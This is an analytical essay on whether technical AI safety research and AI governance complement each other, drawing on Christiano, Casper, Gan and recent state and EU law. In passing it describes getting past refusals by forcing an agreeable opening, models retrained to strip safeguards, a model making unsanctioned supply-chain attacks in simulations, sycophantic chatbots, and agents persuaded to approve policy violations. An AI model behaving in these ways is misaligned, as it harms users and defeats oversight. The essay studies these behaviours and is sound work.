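# Do Technical AI Safety Research and AI Governance Depend on Each Other?

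## What technical safety research and AI governance are

Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave safely, or to find out whether they do. AI governance is the set of processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Much of the work in both fields is meant to keep AI from causing serious harm, but people in the two fields tend to have different training and write for different readers. Machine-learning researchers change or examine models, while lawyers, officials and policy researchers work on the rules, agencies and agreements around them.

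Refusals are probably the most familiar product of technical safety research. A chatbot asked how to make a nerve agent will normally decline because its developer, after the main phase of training on text, trained it further to refuse such requests. This extra training, called fine-tuning, is imperfect. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of open problems, notes that an attacker who gets a model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase will often get the rest of the answer too, probably because fine-tuning mainly changes the beginning of a response.

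Other technical researchers look inside the model. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces a word, and researchers can record those numbers and search them for signs of what the model is computing. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Todd and others, which found that a small number of components carry a compact representation of the task, and that this representation triggers the model to perform it. This work needs white-box access, meaning that the researcher can examine the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal states. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

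On the governance side, licensing and incident-reporting rules regulate what companies do without directly changing their models. A licensing rule would forbid a company to release a model until an authority had approved it, much as drug regulators do with medicines. An incident-reporting rule is more modest and requires a company to tell the state when something has gone badly wrong. New York has passed one for developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. From January 2027, they must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the statute.

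The border between technical safety research and AI governance is already a little blurred, and the usual definitions blur it further. Anwar and colleagues call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which depends on how people deploy and use the system as well as on how engineers built it. They call a system aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, so better alignment makes a system more dangerous if the developer intends harm. They use "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, including tests of its behaviour and records showing that the developer followed responsible practices. When a regulator wants proof that a model is safe, technical researchers produce a good part of that assurance.

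### The word "sociotechnical"

Writers who dislike the split between technical work and governance often use the word "sociotechnical". Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace it to studies of labour in coal mining, particularly Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of British pits where new machinery had broken up the miners' small crews. Zhang and colleagues reduce the resulting theory to two principles. The social and technical parts of a system interact, so the success of the whole depends on both. The two parts must also fit each other, so a designer has to improve them jointly. On this view, improving a mine's machinery without considering how the miners work together can make the mine as a whole worse.

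Zhang and colleagues argue that AI research no longer considers social and technical components together. Most methods for aligning a model take the objective as given and work on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. This leaves a gap between the setting where developers build a model and the setting where people use it. They add that research treating AI as part of a sociotechnical system has mostly covered only the social components, such as governance and evaluation methods.

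The 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues builds this division into its research agenda, which lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Thirteen of the challenges are scientific or engineering problems, such as predicting a model's capabilities or stopping attackers from getting round its refusals. The other five are labelled "sociotechnical": whose values to build into models, malicious use, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption, and the weakness of governance. The survey groups these five together because they mainly require expertise from outside AI, and because nobody can study them without looking at the companies, politics and people involved with the model. Anwar and colleagues also expected the methods to differ. Technical work relies on benchmarks and automated scores, while sociotechnical work treats such numbers as one part of a larger, qualitative picture.

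They did not think the distinction was a deep one. Technical and sociotechnical challenges, they wrote, "are not completely independent or mutually exclusive", and they separated the two so that machine-learning researchers would stop neglecting the social problems as messy or out of scope. Their list shows the overlap. Among the obstacles to governance they name a lack of scientific understanding and of technical tools. Under malicious use they name the lack of any good mechanism for recognising a model's output and tracing it to its source, which is an engineering problem. They made one asymmetric claim, that solving every technical problem on the list would still leave the sociotechnical ones unsolved.

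So "sociotechnical" has never been a synonym for governance, and by 2026 its meaning had loosened further. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025. They take sociotechnical alignment to mean the social desirability of an AI system's behaviour, such as whether it is fair, respectful or consistent with a culture's norms. In this sense, the word describes a target for training and measurement that need not involve institutions. When they labelled each paper by what it was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified".

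Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, uses the same phrase for something much closer to the coal-mining idea. Wa Nkongolo describes the field as moving from technical alignment, where a system faithfully carries out its operator's intentions, to sociotechnical alignment, where the system and the organisations around it serve the public. Regulation is meant to bring about this change by turning public values into enforceable duties, such as mandatory impact assessments. This may be a fair description of what governance scholars want, but Dönmez and Falenska's findings give little support to it as a description of what researchers do. They found that papers on sociotechnical alignment still concentrate on technical aspects and safety constraints, although a collection drawn from an archive of computational linguistics would lean that way in any case.

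"Alignment" also has several meanings. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, distinguishes three: that a system does its tasks reliably, that it does not make society worse, and that it does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. Only the second treats the thing to be aligned as a deployed system in its social setting. These aims can also conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want models that make fewer false statements, while someone worried about a takeover may object that this makes the models more competent without making them easier to control. The amount of technical safety research is therefore not a single quantity, even before governance is considered.

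A sociotechnical approach treats an AI system and the people, firms and institutions around it as one system. This is the most useful sense of "sociotechnical" and the closest to the word's origin.

### Complements and substitutes

Whether the two kinds of work depend on each other is partly a question of how the value of one changes with the amount of the other. Economists call two things complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, and substitutes if each is worth less.

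Fire protection includes both complements and substitutes. Smoke alarms that call the fire brigade complement it, because the alarms are more useful in a town with a good brigade, and the brigade saves more houses when it is called early. Sprinklers are closer to a substitute, because a building that can put out its own fires needs the brigade less. Complements can still be useful on their own, as when an alarm wakes people in a village with no brigade.

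To state the same idea in algebra, let V(t, g) be the safety that results from an amount t of technical research and an amount g of governance. One more unit of technical research adds V(t+1, g) − V(t, g). If that gain grows as g grows, technical research and governance are complements. If it shrinks, they are substitutes. If it stays the same, they are independent, and anyone choosing between them can judge each on its own merits. Nobody has measured V, so arguments about the relationship rest on cases and mechanisms.

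Whether the two fields are substitutes or complements matters to a donor with ten million dollars to give away, or to a graduate who could enter either field. If they are substitutes, heavy spending by others on technical research is a reason to expect less from governance, and the donor may do best to find whichever buys more safety per dollar and stick with it. If they are complements, that same spending makes governance a better investment, and the graduate should ask which kind of worker is in short supply. Confusing the two wastes money in either direction. Treating complements as substitutes, for example, produces tools that no institution uses or rules that no one can check.

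Technical safety research may substitute for AI governance in some cases and complement it in others. A cheap training method that made every model reliably safe would be a substitute, because it would leave regulators with less to do. A test that detects dangerous capabilities is more like a complement, because it becomes more valuable once somebody has the authority to act on the result. Research in technical AI governance, which develops technical analysis and tools to support governance, is meant to be complementary in this way.

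### The tools and the laws

Much of the dispute is about whether technical research can supply what rule-makers need, and three tools come up repeatedly. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs, and the search through a model's internal numbers described above is an example. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are, how many there are and what their owners use them for.

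The European Union's AI Act is the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans some practices, such as social scoring. It also puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission explains that companies can show they comply with those duties by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

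Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

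In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of "frontier" (most advanced) models, according to the law firm Cooley's note *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain the power to check what they say. The report warns that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, so these government checks are still partly a plan.

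New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) closely follows California's approach and will require frontier developers to publish risk documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Registration for large developers has opened, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

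People who agree on these definitions still disagree about where effort should go. Some think technical safety research must come first, because no rule can make a company use a safety technique that nobody has invented. Others would put institutions first, because a technique protects no one if companies have no reason to adopt it and nobody can make them. A third group thinks neither will achieve much unless the other advances with it.

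## The case for putting technical safety first

The best argument for putting technical research first is that technical progress determines how much people must give up to follow the rules, and therefore how likely governance is to succeed. When a law requires companies to use only safe AI, most will comply if safe systems are almost as good as unsafe ones, and the regulator will have only a few violators to pursue. But if safe systems cost ten times as much to run, obeying the law may put a company out of business, and many will cheat, lobby against it or move abroad.

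Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, turned this argument into a simple model in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital.

### Christiano's model

Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with available technology. As AI gets cheaper, human involvement becomes a bigger handicap, so in the long run an efficient system can use hardly any human labour. He calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want. The users of a safe system keep effective control of most of the money or influence it gains.

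Christiano measures efficiency by comparing a system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. He measures safety as the fraction of the output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to other ends. In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to efficiency, so the amount the user receives is proportional to efficiency multiplied by safety.

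Suppose an unsafe system has an efficiency of 1 and a safety of 0.6, meaning that 40% of its output goes to ends its user never chose. A perfectly safe competitor with an efficiency of 0.9 gives its user 0.9 instead of 0.6, so even a selfish user would choose it. But if the safe competitor's efficiency is only 0.1, a selfish user does six times better with the unsafe system. Christiano also expects some people to run unsafe systems for other reasons. They may share the values the system pursues, or somebody who shares those values may pay them.

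The gap in efficiency matters so much because returns compound. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in the current world would multiply an unsafe investor's proportional influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure compares the advantage with average economic growth and the higher one with the return on other investments. He does not give the calculation, but a simple one reproduces his range. If ordinary wealth grows at a continuous rate r and unsafe wealth at k times that rate, the ratio of unsafe to ordinary wealth grows over T years by a factor of

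e^((k − 1)rT).

With k = 10 and T = 10, an investor's wealth relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of about 30 at a growth rate of 3.8%, and about 1,000 at 7.7%. At the higher rate, an investor who began with a thousandth of everyone else's combined wealth would match it after ten years. With an advantage of only 10% (k = 1.1), the relative gain is between 4% and 8% per decade, which a small tax on unsafe systems could cancel.

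A tenfold gap therefore makes coordination very hard. The temptation to defect is large, there is little time to respond, and a ban that stops 99% of unsafe investment may still fail because the remaining 1% grows so fast. Christiano considers several social solutions, including cooperation among researchers, international restrictions, and a single careful project that keeps a long lead over its rivals. He is sceptical of most of them and would be surprised if international politics could block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient. For a small gap, he thinks much weaker measures would be enough. Researchers often prefer projects they think benefit people, which would slightly handicap the unsafe ones, and regulation in the most efficient jurisdictions might offset the rest of the gap.

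He concludes that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one, so technical researchers should aim to raise the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90%. Going from 1% to 10% would leave a gap that society probably still could not manage, and going from 90% to 100% matters less because social solutions can probably cover the difference.

These thresholds are Christiano's judgements, and they depend on how fast the economy grows. If AI raised the continuous growth rate to 50% a year, a 10% advantage would multiply relative wealth by about 1.65 per decade. A gap that looks harmless today would then need much stronger governance.

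Researchers now usually call the gap the "alignment tax". According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance. For anything in between, the entry credits Christiano with two approaches, getting companies and governments to accept the tax or reducing it through research. Part of the tax is delay, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

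### Where the two kinds of work are substitutes

Christiano writes that any solution requires both technical and social progress, but that strength on one front can compensate for weakness on the other. These claims are compatible because the two kinds of work are complements when the gap is large and substitutes when it is small. The table below illustrates this with invented probabilities of a good outcome.

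| Efficiency gap | Weak institutions | Strong institutions | Gain from strong institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| Twofold | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Technical progress narrows the gap, which moves the world down the table. As the gap shrinks from tenfold to twofold, strong institutions become more valuable because they now face a problem they can solve, so technical and governance work are complements. Below twofold, each technical improvement leaves institutions with less to do, so the two are substitutes. Christiano's own estimates put the turning point anywhere from a 10% gap to a tenfold one.

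The model gives technical research priority only in a limited sense. When the gap is very large, ordinary governance achieves little until researchers have narrowed it. In the middle of the table, a donor who ignored institutions would miss the best opportunity. Christiano accepts that extremely strict coordination could work whatever the size of the gap, but he calls such approaches draconian and doubts that they are feasible.

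The effects of some policies also depend on technical facts that policymakers may not know. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models what happens when a government makes inputs such as computing power cheaper for AI developers. Cheaper inputs can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more compute. A government that subsidised compute without knowing which improves faster would risk making AI more dangerous.

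### Does a fast takeoff leave time for institutions?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano thinks his model applies at any speed, but in a postscript he considers a takeoff that lasts only days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone else caught up. He calls this an easy social solution because the developer would have no competitors left to coordinate with, but that doesn't mean it would be desirable. Safe AI could also be much less efficient and still be good enough. If it were ten times less efficient, the takeover might take ten weeks instead of one, which would matter only if a rival were close behind. Someone who expects such a takeoff should care most about raising safe systems from 0.001% to 10% efficiency. Christiano thinks this scenario is unlikely.

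People more often use takeoff speed to argue that institutions will be too slow to matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a takeoff of 18 months at full speed. The period starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. New York's RAISE Act leaves nine months, half that period, between the governor's signature and the date when companies must start reporting incidents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns more generally that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. If they don't, the only safety measures that matter may be the ones developers have already built into their systems.

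But a fast takeoff is a problem for technical research too. The same paper notes that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) estimates that learning to reliably shape the goals of advanced systems may take decades. If that is right, an 18-month takeoff would leave too little time for technical research as well as legislation.

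The natural reply is that both rules and tools must be ready beforehand. A legislature need not act quickly if it has already passed a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability. But writing such a rule early is difficult, as Gan's model illustrates. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, without delaying development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up.

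In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet the cap. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. The whole takeoff can last at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay), and the company also needs time and chips to develop the models. Gan calculates that no policy can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the regulator has to write the rule before it is known.

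Gan's preferred policy is to put all computing power into safety research first, then follow the original development schedule with a delay. This works because the company's computing power quadruples every year. After a year's wait, it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend more of the rest on safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These percentages are illustrations, because the scenario's inputs are largely the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model is more useful for showing how the quantities depend on each other. Productive technical research makes a strict rule less burdensome, as technical-first advocates would expect, but in the model the research also depends on the rule, because without it the company spends only 5% of its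 computing power on safety.

The main scenario also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage of takeoff, which may be too optimistic about early research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the argument that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. On this argument, researchers need powerful models to study because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and advanced AI could also do some of the research itself. They present this as part of the case for racing, which they reject, but it is still a difficulty for anyone who wants to finish the technical work during an early pause. In Gan's own analysis, keeping both promises becomes harder to guarantee if early research is less productive.

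Some preparation is possible now. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends drawing up research agendas and experimental protocols before AI can do safety research, and notes that AI companies had no detailed public plans for using automated researchers.

Technical work can also give institutions more time to adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading models released six months apart. Expert testers needed ten minutes to find a way past the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Testers have found a way past the protections of every system the institute has tested, but strong protections on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments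 can strengthen their rules and defences.

### Would aligned AI solve the coordination problem?

A more radical argument for putting technical work first is that today's institutional problems will soon be obsolete. A commenter made this argument in response to a 2025 essay by Stephen Casper, who argues that AI safety is mainly an unending institutional struggle. The commenter wrote that if people learn to control or align powerful AI, the "gameboard" for global coordination will change completely, and that if they fail, humans will no longer have a role in it.

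The commenter argues that most coordination problems are things "you can solve by being smarter". Systems vastly more competent than people could find agreements that human negotiators miss, and could design better institutions to uphold those agreements. The commenter expects a critical period of a few decades at most, ending when humanity hands control to a more intelligent successor. Much of the work of making sure the successor shares human preferences would be technical. On this view, people who spend the critical period repairing present-day institutions are working on the wrong problem.

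Casper answered that this seemed to assume it was inevitable or desirable for a small group to take over from normal institutions, and that such a belief can be used to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied assuming this, arguing that institutions have adapted to earlier technologies, including the internet, and that advanced AI would change them again, possibly by more honest means than people used in the past.

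The commenter is probably right about some coordination problems. Two countries that both want to stop an arms race may fail because neither can check what the other is doing, and better technology could help them. But more capable AI helps less when countries want incompatible things. If each side's AI faithfully serves that side, both may just become better at competing. Companies and countries also need to coordinate during the dangerous period before anyone has built aligned AI, when it can't yet help them.

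Someone must also decide whom an aligned system obeys. Christiano's definition of safety leaves this open, since a system that hands all its output to a dictator would still get the maximum score of 1. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct goals, which belong to whoever operates a system, from social goals, which account for everyone it affects. Achieving direct goals can make social goals harder to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of aligned AI as a catastrophic risk, because a group that controlled sufficiently powerful AI could use it to dominate the world.

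Technical choices can make this problem better or worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that whether alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse is an empirical question. It proposes looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving the operator fine-grained control over the system's behaviour. If such methods work, researchers could reduce the risk of takeover without adding much to the risk of misuse, though engineering cannot settle who should be in charge.

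### Do safety techniques speed up deployment?

Casper also objects that progress in alignment can shorten timelines and make misuse worse. A company that can make its models behave well can sell them sooner and to more people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares this with seatbelts and other safety features, which can lead people to take more risks because they feel protected.

In Christiano's model, the aim is to deploy safe systems more widely, because each customer who chooses one takes business away from unsafe competitors. This is a good answer if a technique removes the main danger, but a weaker one if it makes a model pleasant enough to sell and leaves rare, severe failures in place. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could have this second effect, because testers can still get past the refusals.

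*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety research, capability research and customers compete for the same chips, so safety research can also slow the frontier when it takes chips from capability research. Jha and colleagues warn that censors could use alignment methods, but they still oppose halting alignment research. They cite reports of suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect failures to become more harmful as AI acts with less supervision. For some techniques but not others, the added safety probably outweighs the risk from extra deployment.

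### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Christiano's model assumes that people can tell when a system has become safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave reasons to doubt this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability, using a correlation that runs from −100% to 100%.

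Many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Scores on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, had an 82.2% correlation with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

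On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation between capability and score was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text adventures. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while tests of how it behaves may not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

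Later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge results correlated at 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge under one scoring method, but at only 0.16 under another. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score. The three benchmarks that most of the models completed also ranked the same 18 models in different orders, so a developer could change which model looked safest by choosing a different benchmark.

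Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Results on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of bias, were closer to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

These findings weaken the technical-first case in one respect, because nobody can aim for a 10% gap without some way of measuring safety. But they also remove one excuse for neglecting technical safety work, which is that safety will improve anyway as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. In September 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's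 GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, found that safety training reduced vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict.

Targeted technical work seems to help, and it will not happen automatically as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of a model's protections mostly to the effort and money its developer puts into them, and each developer decides how much to put in.

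## The case for putting institutions first

As long as each developer decides how much to spend on safety, a new safety technique will mostly help the companies that are already careful. It will do little about reckless developers, malicious users or harms that no single company controls. People who hold this view want laws, regulators and courts to deal with those dangers, and they think technical research takes too much of the available talent.

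Stephen Casper, whose 2025 essay provoked the "gameboard" reply, sets out the argument in detail. He did his doctorate in computer science at MIT and is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that about half his work was still on technical safeguards.

### Casper's argument

The essay ranges widely, but together with Casper's answers to commenters it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

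- Aligning AI with its operators' goals is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from systemic effects and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible.
- Neither condition is likely to hold once powerful AI has spread.
- People who follow the best safety practices of their time rarely cause disasters.
- Alignment methods are probably good enough already.
- Better alignment can add to the danger by speeding up development and making misuse more harmful.
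- Therefore the AI safety community should give priority to government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

A systemic effect is a harm that many people's choices produce together, without any one culprit. Of these effects, Casper worries most about the public slowly losing power as a few companies come to control very capable AI.

The first premise is hard to deny, since even a perfectly aligned system could serve a dictator. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger asks what would happen if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, or if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter. The first scenario would concentrate extreme power in one person, and the second might lead to something like anarchy, at least until norms adapted.

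Casper expects powerful AI to spread because earlier transformative technologies did. Nuclear weapons could have given one country control of the world in the 1940s, but did not. AI already spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Casper found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a conference summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

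Nuclear technology is also Casper's main example of a solved technical problem that left the danger in place. Reactors and bombs both reliably do what their owners want. Accidents at power plants are rare, but the risk of nuclear war has lasted for generations and will continue for as long as the weapons exist. He thinks AI will be similar, so he rejects the idea of a single critical period after which humanity is safe. The comparison illustrates well what alignment leaves unsolved, but it gives no reason to think that AI engineers are anywhere near as far along as nuclear engineers.

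Casper told Shapira that for every catastrophe caused by a well-meaning developer using the best available methods, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignored those methods or wanted to do harm. He based this on history and recent events, citing three failures from 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT became so sycophantic that it sometimes encouraged users towards suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let users digitally undress people in photographs. He thinks researchers understood all three problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them.

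FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports a test in which Kellin Pelrine, a FAR.AI researcher, asked leading models to persuade people to join terrorist groups and to do other extreme things. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three models from other companies almost never did. The companies evidently knew how to prevent this behaviour, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro without doing so.

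But best practice is least reliable when a technology is new. The Comet, the first jet airliner, met the standards of its day, but two broke up in the air in 1954 because engineers did not yet understand how repeated pressurisation weakened the cabin. Casper's ratio of 10 or 100 to one is a guess about future systems, based on failures of much weaker ones.

Casper's claim that alignment can add to the danger can be put in economic terms as the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many more uses for cheaper steam power. If each deployment of an AI system has a probability p of causing a serious accident, and companies make N deployments, the expected number of accidents is pN. A technique that halves p but leads companies to deploy three times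 as often raises that number by half. Casper finds it hard to see how AI could avoid this effect, but he doesn't measure how N changes with p.

Krueger's "ditch of danger" is the stage when a system is aligned well enough to be profitable but not well enough to trust. He imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, and almost all of that risk falls on people other than the developer. Regulation exists partly to correct this kind of mismatch.

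### Why safety may not belong to the model

Several writers had already argued that it is a mistake to look for safety inside a model. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, also questioned who sets the research agenda, noting that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They concluded that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. After a workshop at Stanford, Lazar also called for deep technical work, combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

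Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more precise argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails a victim a link to a malicious page. The email a model writes may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. All the harm is in the page, which is not part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, because however well it is trained, it lacks the information needed to distinguish a criminal's request from a marketing department's.

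"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked addresses already stop much phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. The paper also recommends that outside testers focus on giving early warning of attackers' new capabilities, because developers have little reason to build the most powerful attacks they can and then admit they can't prevent them.

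This moves the work away from the model, but not always towards institutions, since an email scanner is engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their claim applies mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and other failures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

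Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, reached a similar conclusion from system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents in software-controlled machinery for decades. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for an international summit. Dobbe objected that the report treated safety as a matter of how reliably a model avoids bad outputs.

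Dobbe argues that a component's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition system that makes no mistakes can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation that depends on them is safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe infers that engineers must first decide what safety requires in a particular setting and then work out what the model has to do. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this because it doesn't know the setting in which the model will be used. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests simpler, specialised systems for hospitals, power grids and other places where errors are dangerous.

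Early experiments on groups of AI agents support the idea that safety depends on interactions, which a test of any one agent alone would miss. Patricia Paskov of RAND, a policy research institute, measured how often one AI agent would approve another's request to break a policy. The rate rose from 5% by default to 11% when she prompted the requesting agent to be coercive and 14% when she prompted it to be persuasive, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*.

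Dobbe's argument supports an institutions-first position less than it seems to. He criticises the drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for putting technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups, and wants the two designed together. Neglecting the engineering would repeat the mistake of treating them separately.

### The deepfake example

Casper's best case study is the spread of fake sexual images. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the first widely used system to make near-photographic pictures from a written description. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the generated pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Users could reach the model only through OpenAI's servers. Researchers later got some sexual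 content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of real people.

Four months later, Stability AI released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. Its training data included a substantial amount of pornography and child abuse material. The model came with a filter for sexual content that users could switch off and a licence that nobody could enforce. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach such a model what a particular person looked like from three to five photographs. By September 2023, 34 services for making fake intimate images were attracting more than 24 million visitors a month.

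Casper told a conference in March 2026 that OpenAI had almost perfectly carried out the usual plan of making AI safe by building safe systems, and that it had hardly mattered. As evidence, he cited a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, recorded by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material.

The 26,362% increase is correct, but the base is tiny. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The charity later raised the 2025 count to 3,443. That is about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos it assessed that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

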